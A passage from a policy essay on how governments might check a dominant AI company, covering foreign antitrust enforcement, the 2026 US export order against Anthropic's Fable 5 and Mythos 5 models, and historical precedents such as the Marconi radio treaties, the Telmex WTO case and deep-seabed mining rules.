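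Neither case has yet produced a penalty or a change in a company's products. Two committees of Britain's Parliament also investigated the East India Company, producing 17 reports in about two years in the early 1780s, but Hastings continued to govern Bengal until 1785. Parliament then impeached him, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

### Signs that a company had escaped control

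A company has shown signs of escaping government control when it openly ignores a final court order and the government does nothing because acting would hurt the government more than the company. Breaking a law or quarreling with a minister doesn't meet this test, since companies often do both and then pay fines. Anthropic's refusal in February doesn't meet it either. That was an ordinary contract dispute, since the company lost the business and went to court.

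Governments would probably want an earlier warning. One way to get it is to compare how quickly they can respond with how quickly the company could become able to resist. Let D be the time officials need to notice the danger, A the time to decide what to do, R the time to replace the company's services, and E the time until the company could resist. The government keeps control if

D + A + R < E.

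Suppose noticing takes 60 days, deciding takes 30, and replacement takes the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed itself, for a total of 270 days. The government has plenty of time if the company would need two years to become too powerful, but is about three months too late if the company would need only six months.

The speed of AI progress affects E most. During a 180-day replacement, a model whose capability doubles every six months becomes twice as capable, while one whose capability doubles every month becomes 64 times as capable. This is why people who expect slow progress find the scenario far-fetched, and people who expect very fast progress don't trust existing law to stop it.

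Governments can measure R today. A ministry could switch to another supplier's model for a week and record which services failed. If the time needed to switch rose every year, the government would be losing control even if the company had behaved perfectly. A ministry could also test whether its own staff, using models from other suppliers, could detect a hidden change in its main supplier's model.

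The history of the East India Company is a reason to watch legislators too. Now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares, lawmakers may be able to own them, and so may the pension funds their voters depend on. A legislature might still pass a rule that would cost a quarter of its members money, but the British example is discouraging.

All these tests concern the home government. A US company could pass them all and still cut off a hospital in Nairobi on Washington's orders.

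## Can other countries protect themselves with their own laws?

A government that fears a foreign AI monopoly can apply its own antitrust law to the company without waiting for a treaty. That law can be powerful against a company that wants to keep selling in the country. It protects much less against a company that stops selling there, and hardly at all if the company's home government has ordered it to stop, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

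### How antitrust law reaches a foreign company

Extraterritorial enforcement means applying one country's law to conduct abroad because of its effects at home. An American appeals court established this "effects doctrine" for antitrust in 1945. A Canadian aluminium company had joined a cartel organized in Switzerland, and the court held that the United States could punish agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect American imports and did.

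The European Union's highest court was more cautious. In 1988 it let the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, pursue foreign wood pulp producers because they had carried out their price agreement by selling in Europe. In a 2017 case involving Intel, it accepted that a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect in Europe was enough for EU competition law to apply.

An authority that wants to act against a foreign AI company first has to show that the company's conduct has a domestic effect, such as higher prices for local hospitals. It then gathers evidence by sending written demands or searching local offices. If it finds a violation, it orders the company to change its conduct and usually fines it.

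Collecting the fine is harder, because American courts generally won't enforce another government's penalties. The authority needs assets it can seize itself, such as the company's local bank accounts or money that local customers owe the company. It can also require the company's local staff to answer questions. Most importantly, the company may pay because it wants to keep selling in that country.

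The hypothetical monopolist from earlier sections takes in $2.5 billion a year, so a fine of 10 percent of its worldwide sales would be $250 million. It would probably pay the fine to stay in a market with 20 percent of its customers, where it makes a profit of $400 million a year before training costs. In a country with 1 percent of its customers, the same fine would exceed 12 years of that profit, and the company would leave if leaving let it escape the fine.

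Foreign buyers need their own countries' laws partly because American antitrust law mostly doesn't cover them. In 1982 Congress excluded export business from the Sherman Act unless it has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on American commerce. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 2004, when buyers from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama tried to sue a worldwide vitamin cartel in American courts. It held that they could not sue there over harm independent of the cartel's effects in the United States.

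### General Electric and Honeywell

In October 2000 General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell, another American company, for about $42 billion. GE made jet engines and owned one of the largest aircraft leasing businesses. Honeywell made cockpit electronics, other aircraft parts and engines for business jets. The US Justice Department cleared the merger in May 2001 after the companies agreed to sell Honeywell's helicopter engine business and make a smaller concession on engine repairs. The European Commission blocked the merger on 3 July.

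The two authorities disagreed mainly about discounts. Suppose an airline pays $10 million for engines and $4 million for electronics, and the merged company offers both for $13 million. A rival that makes only electronics has to cut its price to $3 million to match. If its costs are $3.2 million, it will eventually leave the market, and the merged company can then raise its price. American officials gave more weight to the immediate saving, and the Commission gave more weight to the risk of higher prices later. In 2005 an EU court found serious flaws in the Commission's case on discounts, but upheld the ban because the companies competed directly in some engine markets.

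After Europe banned their merger, GE and Honeywell could have been fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide sales, about $15 billion, for merging anyway. They also couldn't merge in America and remain separate in Europe, so the European ban stopped the deal everywhere. A foreign authority can therefore prevent an AI monopoly that would arise through a merger, even when the home state approves. But it can't block a company's decision to stop supplying a product in the same way.

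### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, sets rules for large "gatekeeper" platforms without first requiring proof that they have harmed competition. A gatekeeper normally has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either €7.5 billion in annual EU sales or a market value of €75 billion. It may not favour its own services in search rankings, and it must give business customers access to the data they generate. The Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeated violations.

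Anthropic's market value is far above the financial threshold, but the DMA covers only certain kinds of service. These include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but the 2022 law has no separate category for AI models. The Commission might be able to treat a popular chatbot as a virtual assistant, but it would find it harder to cover a model that a hospital uses through its own software.

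Courts have mostly supported the EU's power over American companies. In July 2026 Apple lost its challenge to how the Commission applied the DMA to the iPhone operating system and App Store, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). But a month earlier, a court partly sided with Meta against the Commission, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

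Older antitrust law works more slowly. In July, the EU's top court upheld a €4.1 billion fine on Google for abusing its dominance through the licences for its Android phone software, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. The Commission had made its decision eight years earlier, in 2018, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

A firm's home government can also retaliate. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. The EU can withstand more of this pressure than Kenya can.

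Some companies respond to such laws by withholding products. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its new AI features in the EU, arguing that the DMA's compatibility rules could make its devices less secure. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. The Commission could fine Apple for favouring its own products, but it had no simple way to make Apple launch new ones in the EU.

### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Run:ai

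An authority can try to stop a company from gaining control of an important part of the supply chain. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). A country that loses access to a hosted model might depend on Hugging Face to download an open-weight one.

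The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of an important distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and neutral between different makers' hardware. MLex expects this promise to become the central issue in the reviews (*Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*). A neutral platform would still be useful to a country with other companies' chips. But if Nvidia made models easier to run on its own processors, countries trying to avoid dependence on a model developer could become more dependent on a chip company. Ten civil society groups warned of this danger in a letter to European authorities, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026).

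The EU may struggle to review NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. It normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in yearly sales in the EU. Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, or about €130 million, so it would fall below the threshold even if all its customers were European. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the company's founders are French and half its employees work in Paris, but these ties don't count toward the threshold because it is based on sales.

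The Commission has sometimes avoided this threshold by asking a member state to refer a merger. In September 2024 the EU's top court limited this practice in a case about two American companies, Illumina and Grail. Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* explains that a member state with its own merger rules can now refer a deal only if those rules allow it to review that deal.

Some countries have therefore given themselves the power to "call in" small deals for review. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* lists Italy, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria and Germany also look at the purchase price, which can show that a company with little revenue is important. Italy's power covers transactions abroad, and companies that don't notify the authority within 30 days face fines, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition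 Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition*.

Italy used this power in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The deal fell below both the Italian and the EU thresholds, but Italy called it in and referred it to the European Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October. The Commission then approved the deal without conditions. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that Nvidia sued in January 2025, after the approval. Nvidia no longer needed to save this purchase, but a victory would make later ones easier.

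The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026), and is due to rule on 16 December. If the Commission wins, a country with call-in powers could try to refer the Hugging Face deal in the same way. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may no longer be able to accept such referrals, and national authorities might have to review the deal separately.

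France's antitrust regulator has also been investigating Nvidia's conduct for several years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that it had almost finished (*France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

### When a company refuses to sell

Competition law can sometimes force a company to supply a customer. In the early 1970s the American company Commercial Solvents refused to sell an Italian drugmaker, Zoja, the raw material for a tuberculosis medicine. Zoja couldn't find an adequate substitute, and Commercial Solvents' Italian subsidiary had begun to make the medicine itself. The European Commission ordered Commercial Solvents and its subsidiary to resume supplies, and Europe's top court upheld the order in 1974.

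In December 2025, before finishing its investigation, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. A similar interim order could protect a hospital if an AI company cut off its access for commercial reasons.

Both companies wanted to keep doing business in Europe. An AI company that had already decided to leave would lose little more by ignoring the order. It would have the most reason to obey if it planned to withdraw only its best model and keep selling the others.

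Even a company that wanted to stay could not safely obey a European supply order if an American export order forbade the sale. Deliberately violating American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. The company could tell a European court that the American government had left it no choice. If the court fined it anyway, it might pay and still refuse to supply, because the fine would be less serious than a criminal case at home.

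### Anthropic's choice in April

Anthropic restricted foreigners' access to its best model before the US government did. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days. It was the only model to have completed the institute's 32-step attack exercise, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

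Anthropic decided that existing safeguards were inadequate for a public release. It offered the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This was a reasonable precaution, but a private company, Anthropic, decided whose systems would get the early protection. By mid-June it had not given the model to any European bank, and the EU was still asking for access, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A European bank had no obvious legal claim to access, because Anthropic was not the dominant supplier of AI in general and had a plausible safety reason to refuse.

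On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of this class, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biological work. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to organizations that already had the Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged such a model too disruptive to release.

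### The June export order

The day after the launch, a well-known AI jailbreaker wrote on X that he had bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

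The order did not forbid Americans from using the models. But Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality on a shared online service, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

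Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had exposed only minor, known software flaws. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find similar flaws, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, banning Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

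Some people thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" because it kept even the British from using the models while the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising its product as dangerous, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

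The G7 summit began in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed whether a few "trusted partners" could be exempt from the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners might be countries or companies.

At a working lunch on 17 June with Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said safe access to the best models was in both sides' "mutual interest". German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries, but that Europe also had to catch up, The National reported.

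According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), G7 leaders agreed to share data and develop common ways to assess AI models. The agreement did not give any of their countries a right to use an AI model.

The US government began to relax the ban on 26 June, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer required a licence, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to let the government test future models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

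The controls lasted 18 days. Most foreign customers could use another model in the meantime, so the direct harm was probably modest. If Anthropic had been the only developer with a good model, the same order could have stopped essential services around the world within hours.

### What became of the trusted partners

The partner scheme became an American approval system whose rules remained unclear. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organizations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing for places in a "trusted partner" programme that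 gave early access to the most advanced models.

Even close US allies had to wait to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organizations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test one of its models before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks.

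Later that month, a British official confirmed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. The White House wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies", an official told Politico (Stan, 2026).

This policy is defensible because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous if it leaks before anyone has fixed them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones and gain nothing from being protected later.

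By November, OpenAI had given NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped the alliance's staff build AI agents in an exercise, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). That arrangement does not protect countries outside NATO.

### Who controlled access?

The gatekeeper is whoever could have given foreign customers access by making a different decision. By this test, control moved from Anthropic to the government within about two months:

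| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Organizations that Anthropic selected | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | The US government for foreigners; Anthropic's shutdown extended the ban to Americans |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American companies and agencies | The US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public worldwide | Anthropic, after the government lifted its ban |
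| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Approved American organizations | Probably both |

The September case is uncertain because Anthropic and the government were working together. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with officials to expand access "as quickly as possible", which suggests it wanted more foreign customers than it could yet serve. But it had also chosen to limit earlier versions.

A foreign customer needs permission from both the company and the company's home government. A law requiring Anthropic to treat foreigners fairly might have helped European banks in April, but it would not have helped them on 12 June. Competition wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter to OpenAI and Google.

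### Open-weight models and domestic computing

A country can prepare for a cut-off by keeping a copy of a good open-weight model, though it can't count on getting the next version. Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters most in cybersecurity, where an attacker with the newest model may find flaws that a defender with an older one misses.

The country also needs computers to run the model. Suppose 100,000 officials each use 200,000 tokens a day, or 20 billion in total. A server that processes 5,000 tokens a second can handle 432 million a day, so 47 servers would be enough if use were spread evenly over the day. If use at the busiest time is four times the average, the government needs 186. At eight chips each, that is about 1,500 chips, a small fraction of the 100,000 or more planned for each of the EU's large computing centres.

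An emergency supply of AI for essential services costs much less than a national effort to train frontier models, but the government has to install and test it before it is needed. A data centre on the country's own soil may still give the government little control if an American cloud company runs the machines, because the US government can give that company orders too.

Europe's planned computing centres will probably still need processors from Nvidia or factories in Taiwan, as Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out. If the United States banned sales of new chips and a fifth of a country's existing chips wore out each year, the country would still have 60 percent of its computing capacity after two years. It would have time to negotiate or find another supplier, unlike Anthropic's customers on 12 June.

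### Bargaining with chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands could respond with an export order of its own. No other company makes machines that match the best chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and the Dutch government already controls where ASML sells them. The government has kept the most advanced ones from China under American pressure. It could use the same powers to threaten to block sales to the United States or to factories that supply American AI companies.

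Carrying out this threat would do damage slowly at first, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have and an advanced chip takes months to make. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would do damage sooner, but it would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories make chips for Europe too. The United States could retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego.

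The EU can also act against foreign governments under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs and limits on services if a country uses trade to force a change in European policy. The June order probably wouldn't have qualified, since Washington gave security as its reason and demanded no policy change from Europe. The Commission's initial examination can also take four months, far longer than the ban lasted.

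Countries that supply chipmaking equipment can use it more effectively to secure a promise of AI access in advance than to end a sudden cut-off. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan could offer reliable supplies in exchange for reliable access, and the United States would then have a reason to keep its promise. Kenya has no comparable equipment to offer, so its hospitals would benefit only if those countries included them in the deal.

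## What happened when treaties were used against private monopolies

Governments have tried several times to control private monopolies by treaty, with results ranging from clear success to rules that never took effect. The most relevant attempts concerned ships' radios, telephone calls to Mexico, monopolies and cartels in general, deep-seabed mining, and patented medicines. The main questions in each are what the companies controlled, what the treaty required, who resisted it and what changed.

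### Marconi's refusal to answer rival radios

Around 1900 the Marconi Company began equipping ships with radio and building shore stations to exchange messages with them. Its stations refused messages from ships that used another company's radio, except in emergencies.

Waterbury (1903), in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*, describes how this became a diplomatic issue. Prince Henry, the German emperor's brother, was returning from the United States on a ship with a German radio. A Marconi station on the Isle of Wight answered the ship, then refused its message after discovering the rival equipment. The emperor responded by calling an international conference. Lykkebo, in *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, a Danish history of the negotiations, treats the story more cautiously but agrees that Germany wanted to make communication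 between different systems compulsory.

Marconi's refusal to exchange messages with ships using rival radios turned its lead in shore stations into a lead in selling radios. Suppose a shipping route has 100 shore stations and Marconi runs 90 of them. A ship with a Marconi radio can reach 90 stations, while one with an equally good rival radio can reach 10. If every station has to answer every ship, both ships can reach all 100, and shipowners can choose a radio by price and quality.

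Nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903. Supporters of the Marconi company argued that it had won its position fairly, and that handling messages from inferior equipment would harm the company and the service. Critics replied that Marconi had refused to compete in side-by-side tests. They also feared that a company that both made the radios and ran the stations would gain a world monopoly and stifle others' research.

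Seven of the nine countries supported a duty to accept messages from any ship. The British delegates declared a "general reserve", according to the *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903* (1903). Italy had a 14-year contract with Marconi and had promised to keep its technical details secret, so it accepted the proposals only with conditions. Italy also wanted compensation for the company, and Britain suggested a surcharge on messages from rival radios, but the other countries rejected both ideas.

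### The 1906 convention

Twenty-seven countries signed a treaty at a second Berlin conference in 1906. It required shore stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of which system they used, and each government promised to impose this duty on the private companies it authorized. It also required governments to approve the stations' charges, which had to be fair and, in most cases, below an agreed maximum.

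The treaty allowed for technical progress by permitting new systems that couldn't communicate with others because of their design. It prohibited devices added solely to block communication. A compatibility rule for AI would need a similar distinction, because a model may work poorly with other companies' software for good technical reasons.

*Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) reports that the Americans led the campaign for the duty, with strong German support. The US Navy was already using eight different systems together. When the Americans proposed requiring ships to communicate with one another as well, the chief British delegate said his side would fight "tooth and nail".

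The conference kept Britain in the treaty by making three concessions:

- Governments could exempt some shore stations if they opened others nearby that served everyone.
- The duty between ships went into a separate agreement, which Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign, according to the Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907).
- Naval and military stations only had to avoid interference and answer distress calls, unless they also served the public.

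Italy signed but said it could not ratify the treaty until its Marconi contracts expired or it renegotiated them.

Historians disagree about Britain's motives. Lykkebo describes one group who think the government was helping Marconi, partly to secure communications within the empire. Others, including Elisabeth Bruton, think it mainly wanted to protect the navy's secrets. Lykkebo found evidence that Britain lobbied smaller European countries in 1904, which supports the first view, although Britain could have had both motives.

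### How Britain and the United States came to comply

In July 1907 opponents of the treaty forced a debate in the House of Commons. The MP Stephen Gwynn argued that Marconi's monopoly rested "not on privilege but upon efficiency", and that the treaty would let rivals use a network the company had paid to build. Sir Edward Sassoon said that ships could simply carry two radios.

Richard Haldane, the war secretary, pointed out to the treaty's opponents that Marconi needed a government licence to operate and had agreed in writing in August 1904, two years before the treaty existed, to follow an international convention if Britain joined one. The House rejected the opponents' motion, according to Hansard (1907), the official record of Parliament, and Britain ratified the treaty.

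In 1909 the Post Office bought Marconi's British stations for communicating with ships. Hansard (1909) records a price of £15,000, which also covered 14 years' use of the company's patents for specified purposes. The Post Office opened the stations to all ships. The company kept its long-distance stations, which communicated with America.

The United States had done much to write the treaty but took longer to join it. Its radio companies opposed regulation, and the Senate failed to approve the treaty in 1908. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reports that one company told Congress, "All that we ask is to be let alone." But shore stations in member countries could refuse to transmit messages to ships from countries outside the treaty. A US Navy officer complained in 1911 that foreign stations accepted American ships' messages only as a courtesy.

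Late that year, the members withdrew America's invitation to the next radio conference, in London. The Senate committee reopened the question in February 1912, and the Senate approved the treaty in April. The members then renewed the invitation. Howeth shows that the committee had begun to reconsider the treaty before the *Titanic* sank that April.

### Did the treaty end the refusals?

By the London conference in June 1912, nobody objected to compulsory communication between systems, and Marconi had given up its policy against it. The company's journal, the Marconi Review (1928), credited the Berlin conference with abolishing that policy.

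Competition also helped. Friedewald (2000) argues that Telefunken, a German company, used better transmitters to help break Marconi's monopoly at sea. *Wireless Rivalry Ends* (1911), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Dominion*, describes a new arrangement that let Marconi and German stations exchange messages on shore and at sea, including ship-to-ship communication, which Britain had refused to make compulsory in 1906.

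The treaty probably brought the change forward and made it harder to reverse. It opened the British shore stations to all ships more than a year before the commercial arrangement. But Marconi remained large, and in 1912 its American subsidiary took over United Wireless, its largest competitor in the United States.

The location of shore stations also helped the treaty's supporters. Each station had to be on some country's coast, so each member could enforce the rule against stations on its own territory. An AI company, by contrast, can serve Kenya from a data centre in Virginia, where Kenya can't enforce such a rule.

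### Mexico and the price of a telephone call

In the 1990s, governments began opening their telephone markets to competition, but new companies still had to connect to the networks of the old monopolies. To deal with this, the World Trade Organization (WTO) Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications wrote a short set of rules called the *Reference Paper* (1996). The rules bind a government only if it includes them in its WTO commitments. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) found that about 63 of 69 governments had accepted them at least in part.

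The rules apply to any "major supplier", a company that can materially affect price and supply because it controls essential facilities or has a strong market position. A facility is essential if only one or a few companies provide it and others can't feasibly replace it. Governments must make sure a major supplier connects other companies on non-discriminatory terms, at prices based on cost. They also need a regulator that is independent of every supplier.

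This definition would be a useful starting point for an AI treaty because it covers substitutes as well as market position. But essential facilities are easier to identify in telephony than in AI, since there are few ways to reach a telephone customer.

The United States used the rules against Mexico, the home country of Telmex, its dominant telephone company. An American telephone company had to pay a Mexican one to complete a call to Mexico. Mexican law let Telmex negotiate the price, which every Mexican company then had to charge. Mexican rules also divided incoming calls among the companies according to how many outgoing calls each one handled. A smaller company therefore couldn't attract more American calls by offering a lower price.

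About 80 percent of calls between the United States and Mexico started in the United States, so Americans paid most of the cost. American telephone companies estimated that they and their customers had overpaid by more than $1 billion since 2000, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Wins Telecommunications Case against Mexico in WTO* (2004). The companies had an interest in a high estimate.

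The US government complained to the WTO in August 2000. In April 2004 a WTO panel found that Mexico had broken its commitments by failing to ensure connection at cost-based prices, to prevent anti-competitive practices by Telmex, and to give American companies fair access to Mexican lines. The panel rejected a fourth claim because Mexico had never promised to let American companies complete calls from the United States over leased lines.

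Mexico could not excuse the pricing system on the grounds that Mexican law required it, a lesson Wellenius, Galarza and Guermazi draw from the ruling. This matters for AI because a home state may support its leading company's monopoly.

Mexico agreed in a settlement to abolish the single price and the division of incoming calls within two months, according to the ITU's *World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Body Adopts Panel Report on Mexican Measures*. It had 13 months to let companies resell long-distance service. It published the last of the new rules in August 2005, and the United States said it was satisfied, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*.

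The case took five years from complaint to compliance, whereas an AI customer might need help within weeks. If Americans overpaid by about $250 million a year, as the industry's estimate implies, those five years would have cost them about $1.25 billion. WTO rulings normally require a country to change its rules but not to refund past losses.

### What the ruling left in place

The dispute mainly helped foreign callers. Telmex remained dominant at home, although Mexico had reduced some domestic connection charges during the earlier talks. RCR Wireless reported in 2012 that the leading companies still had 80 percent of fixed-line and 70 percent of mobile telephony. The OECD estimated that weak competition in telecommunications had cost Mexico $26 billion a year between 2005 and 2009, or 1.8 percent of its GDP. Prices fell sharply after Mexico passed its own reforms in 2013, according to the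 OECD's *Reforming telecommunications in Mexico*.

In Mexico, a treaty protected foreigners first because their government, the United States, was powerful enough to insist. It bought most of Mexico's exports and could have retaliated with tariffs. This is the opposite of the pattern in the last section, where national law protected a country's own citizens better than foreigners.

A small country suing the United States would be in a much weaker position. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on internet gambling. The United States did not reopen its market, and in 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial amount for the American economy.

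The system is also weaker now than during the Telmex dispute. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so it has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore stall the ruling by appealing, unless it has agreed to another procedure.

### Three attempts at general rules

The Telmex rules covered one industry. Governments have tried three times to agree on rules against monopolies and cartels in every industry, but no attempt produced binding rules that took effect worldwide.

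The Havana Charter of 1948 would have created an International Trade Organization. The United States had asked for a chapter on restrictive business practices, partly because of the cartels that had divided world markets before the war. Each member promised to act against companies whose practices restrained competition, limited access to markets or fostered monopolistic control, if those practices harmed trade or production. The organization could investigate complaints and recommend remedies, but each government would decide what action to take.

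Fifty-three countries signed the Charter, but it needed the support of the US Congress. Some American business groups thought the Charter interfered too much, while others thought it had too many exceptions to free trade. In December 1950 the Truman administration said it would not ask Congress for approval again, and the organization planned under the Charter was never created. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments had meant as a temporary arrangement, survived without the Charter's chapter on monopolies.

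Developing countries revived the idea in the 1970s because they worried about the power of multinational companies. They wanted binding rules, but wealthy countries insisted on voluntary ones, and in 1980 the UN adopted a voluntary code known as the Set. Under the code, companies should not abuse a dominant position, for example by pricing below cost to destroy competitors. But it forbids the UN body that oversees it from judging the conduct of a particular company or government, so officials can discuss AI monopolies there but can't rule that one exists.

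The European Union led the third attempt, at the WTO. A working group began studying competition policy in 1997, and the EU proposed basic principles, a ban on the worst cartels, and voluntary cooperation between competition authorities. This modest plan would have done little about a company that became dominant on its own. American officials doubted that the WTO should oversee antitrust decisions, and many developing countries feared that the rules would mainly help foreign companies enter their markets.

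The talks broke down at a meeting in Cancún in September 2003. On 1 August 2004 WTO members dropped competition from the current round of negotiations, abandoning a competition rule for other industries. Two months earlier they had adopted the Telmex ruling, which enforced a competition rule for telephone companies.

One explanation is that a rule for a single industry lets governments see what they will gain and lose. The members that accepted the telephone rules got access to one another's markets. With a general rule, a government can't predict which of its companies will be accused, or by whom. An AI treaty would have the same advantage as the telephone rules, because it would also cover a single industry.

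### Mining the deep seabed

In the 1970s, several groups of mostly Western companies developed ways to collect metal-rich rocks from the ocean floor. Developing countries feared that these companies would take the best sites before anyone else had the technology. The seabed rules were therefore meant to prevent a monopoly before the industry existed, as an early AI treaty would be.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention made the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to manage it. The Authority would have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A private miner, sponsored by a state, had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would choose half of it to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries.

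The Convention also limited how much seabed one country and the companies it sponsored could hold. Within a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around a proposed site, a country's total outside the reserved areas could not exceed 30 percent, or

0.30 × 400,000 = 120,000 square kilometres.

Another limit was 2 percent of all the seabed that the Authority had not reserved or closed to mining. Because these limits applied to countries, a government could not avoid them by sponsoring several companies. An AI treaty that limited only each company's market share would not stop a government from doing this. The data on models show that a market can have many companies but only two important countries.

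The most controversial rule required miners to sell the Enterprise their equipment and know-how on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market. Developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved site could have the same right. Miners that used another company's technology had to get that company's promise to sell it too.

The United States voted against the Convention in 1982, and President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. Compulsory technology transfer was one of his main objections, along with limits on production and America's lack of guaranteed influence over decisions. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Because the countries with much of the technology stayed out, the duty to share it would have bound few of the companies that mattered.

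By the early 1990s, metal prices were too low for seabed mining to be profitable, and more governments favoured markets over state planning. In 1994, before the Convention took effect, governments agreed to change its rules. The agreement cancelled the compulsory transfer of mining technology. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy the technology on the open market or form joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask miners and their governments to help. The agreement kept the protection against one country monopolizing the seabed.

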